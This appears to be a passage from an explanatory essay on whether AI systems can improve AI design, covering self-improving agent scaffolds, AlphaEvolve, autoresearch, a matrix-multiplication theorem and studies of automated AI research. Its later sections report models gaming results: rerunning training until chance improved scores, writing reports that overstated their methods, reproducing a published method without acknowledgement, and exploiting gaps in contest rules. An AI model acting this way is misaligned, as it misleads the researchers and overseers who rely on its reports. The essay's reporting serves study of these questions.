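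The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The improver had 50 rounds to produce a good grader and could not change itself during them. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs, grouped by which parts came from the earlier tasks.

| Parts carried over | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task part only | 0.10 |
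| Improver only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. The evolved agents scored zero as graders, yet they could produce graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time, which makes the improver a small-scale example of a designer of specialists. It had learned to record which changes worked and to leave notes for later rounds, and these habits are useful in any field. People had adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the same two earlier jobs, but its agents gained nothing on grading.

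In a longer test, the improver was again free to change itself. After 200 rounds, agents that started with the evolved parts reached 0.64 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier learning gave agents a head start without clearly raising the level they reached. When the system started from a strong human-built grader, it raised accuracy on the full test only from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

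The specialists also contained a general-purpose language model. This model could read a mathematical argument before the experiment began, and the improver had to organise that ability. A designer without such a model would have had to create the ability, which is much harder.

### Changing the model itself

Newer work has mostly continued to improve the scaffold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different lines of agents handled the same task and uses the differences to guide the next change, but the improvements are still in the workflow. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this line of research as a search over designs for the "harness", another name for the scaffold.

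Such a search can find better ways to use a model, but the model's abilities limit the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper and left retraining models to future work because of its cost. The experiments therefore do not rebut Walsh's argument. His distinction between doing a task and improving one's ability to learn it concerns the learning algorithm, which none of these agents changed.

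OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the stage after a model's main training run, in which developers improve its behaviour and its skill at particular kinds of task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI said that Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks.

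The case shows that an AI system can do a substantial part of the work of making another. But Luna is the smaller and cheaper model, so Sol did not produce a model better than itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, add that the 81-page card does not mention Sol's part in training Luna, which leaves outsiders with little information for judging Sol's contribution.

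METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) tested a different step in the loop, whether better models help people do design work faster. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

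This is direct evidence that a better model can speed up at least one piece of machine design, but the task was narrow and people directed the work. A faster script also saves computing power, but that makes the next model a better designer only if someone uses the savings to train it.

### Narrow successes

AI systems have succeeded most clearly at design where a computer can score each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A language model produces variations on the best programs so far, an evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring ones become the starting point for the next round. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

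Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to help train Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve runs on. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the training software. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Gemini thus helped to reduce Gemini's training time, a small example of an AI system contributing to its own development. If every generation cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. The 23% improvement to one operation saved only 1% overall because that operation took up a small part of the total time, an instance of Amdahl's law.

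People also do much of the thinking that makes such searches work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the program to valid solutions. It searched well once someone had found a good way to state the problem.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simpler loop in 2026, called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent found about 20 useful changes, which together cut by about 11% the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The changes also worked on a larger model, though one still tiny by current standards.

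In August 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested 18 models on a similar contest to train a small language model quickly, with runs of up to eight days. The company had no "strong conviction" that methods from such a contest would carry over to real training. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set the record in another contest, to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and that it also excelled at exploiting gaps in the rules.

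Each of these systems performed narrow tasks using a language model that can also translate, write essays and answer legal questions. They are therefore not examples of the machine in the design-only premise, which is good at design and poor at everything else.

### Why a faster method need not speed up training

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a theorem about matrix multiplication can look like a breakthrough in machine design. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

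The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large. It leaves out a constant factor, which can determine which method is faster at the sizes people use. If the school method takes n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices and the new one takes K × n^2.25, the new method is faster only when n^0.75 is greater than K. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, roughly the scale of those in large language models, n^0.75 is 1,000, so the new method is slower if K is above 1,000.

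If K is a million, the new method catches up only when the matrices have 100 million rows and columns. One such matrix would contain 10 quadrillion numbers and fill about 20,000 terabytes at two bytes each. Earlier methods with record exponents had such large constants that nobody used them in practice.

Counting arithmetic steps also leaves out much of what a chip does. AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, and they spend a lot of time moving numbers in and out of memory. A method with fewer multiplications may move more data or produce larger rounding errors. AlphaEvolve's saving came from fitting ordinary multiplication more closely to a particular chip, rather than from reducing the number of multiplications.

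The theorem also limits future designers. With exact general methods of this kind, doubling the size of very large matrices must multiply the work by about 4.8 in the long run. Before the theorem, it was possible to hope for a factor of 4, but no designer, however intelligent, can reach that with these methods.

### Mathematics and AI research

AI systems have recently solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems until it was proved with AI in November 2026. That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

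AI systems have done much worse on tests of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new post-training method. Epoch AI measured the results against a method that human researchers had published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model learns only from a score for each attempt. The published method also uses written feedback, such as an error message that explains why a program failed.

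GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen this paper. Each received 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training, but no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their methods look more original and effective than they were.

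Newer models already knew the answer, probably because their training data included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper's full text, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

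Owen and Bye set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a published success, since most ideas that human researchers try never become one. A good human team with the same budget and no internet might also have failed to find a comparable method. The experiment shows that the models could not match a strong human result on demand, but it does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

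Kirgis and colleagues set a broader task, giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

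The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents also proposed hypotheses much like the human authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ambitious ones within hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent.

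Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the scores were far from the borderline, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

In both Epoch AI's study and Kirgis and colleagues' study, the weak point was the models' judgement about uncertain evidence. Epoch AI found that Fable 5.1 abandoned a working method after a few bad results, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned their best hypotheses. Epoch AI's models also struggled to carry out a known idea, while the other agents handled all the engineering. These results don't conflict, because getting an experiment to run is easier than knowing what to conclude from it.

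### What the contrast can show

Part of the gap between mathematics and AI research may come from how people have measured the two. The proofs date from November 2026, while the research tests used models that were already months old. AI companies announce the problems their systems solve, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues chose their questions before knowing how the systems would do. A fair comparison would give the same models a fixed list of open problems in both fields.

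Another part of the difference is surely real. A proof checker settles whether an argument is correct and gives the same answer every time, whereas testing a new training method takes expensive experiments whose results vary by chance. This helps explain why AI systems do well in contests with a quick and reliable score and badly when they must decide what counts as success.

A machine can therefore be good at mathematics without being good at AI research, at least for a time. This counts against the idea that enough intelligence of any kind would make a machine a good designer of machines. But the design-only premise requires skill at machine design to develop before other abilities, and none of these experiments produced a machine that was excellent at design and poor at other things. Current models write, translate and prove theorems well, while their research judgement is among their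 weaker abilities. If abilities keep developing in that order, a machine that surpasses people at all of AI research will already be very general, as Erdil and Barnett's argument about research jobs suggests.

Machine design also looks less like a single ability when examined closely. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, on a scale from 0 to 5. A single score for G would hide the difference between tasks such as fixing a broken training run, which agents now do well, and deciding whether to continue a line of research.

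How much that difference matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions may be the ones that matter most. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of a measurable score. If most of it is steady improvement, systems like AlphaEvolve and autoresearch already do a crude version of the work that an intelligence explosion would need. If progress depends on occasional new ideas that would not have done well on any existing score, the missing judgement could hold back the rest of the work.
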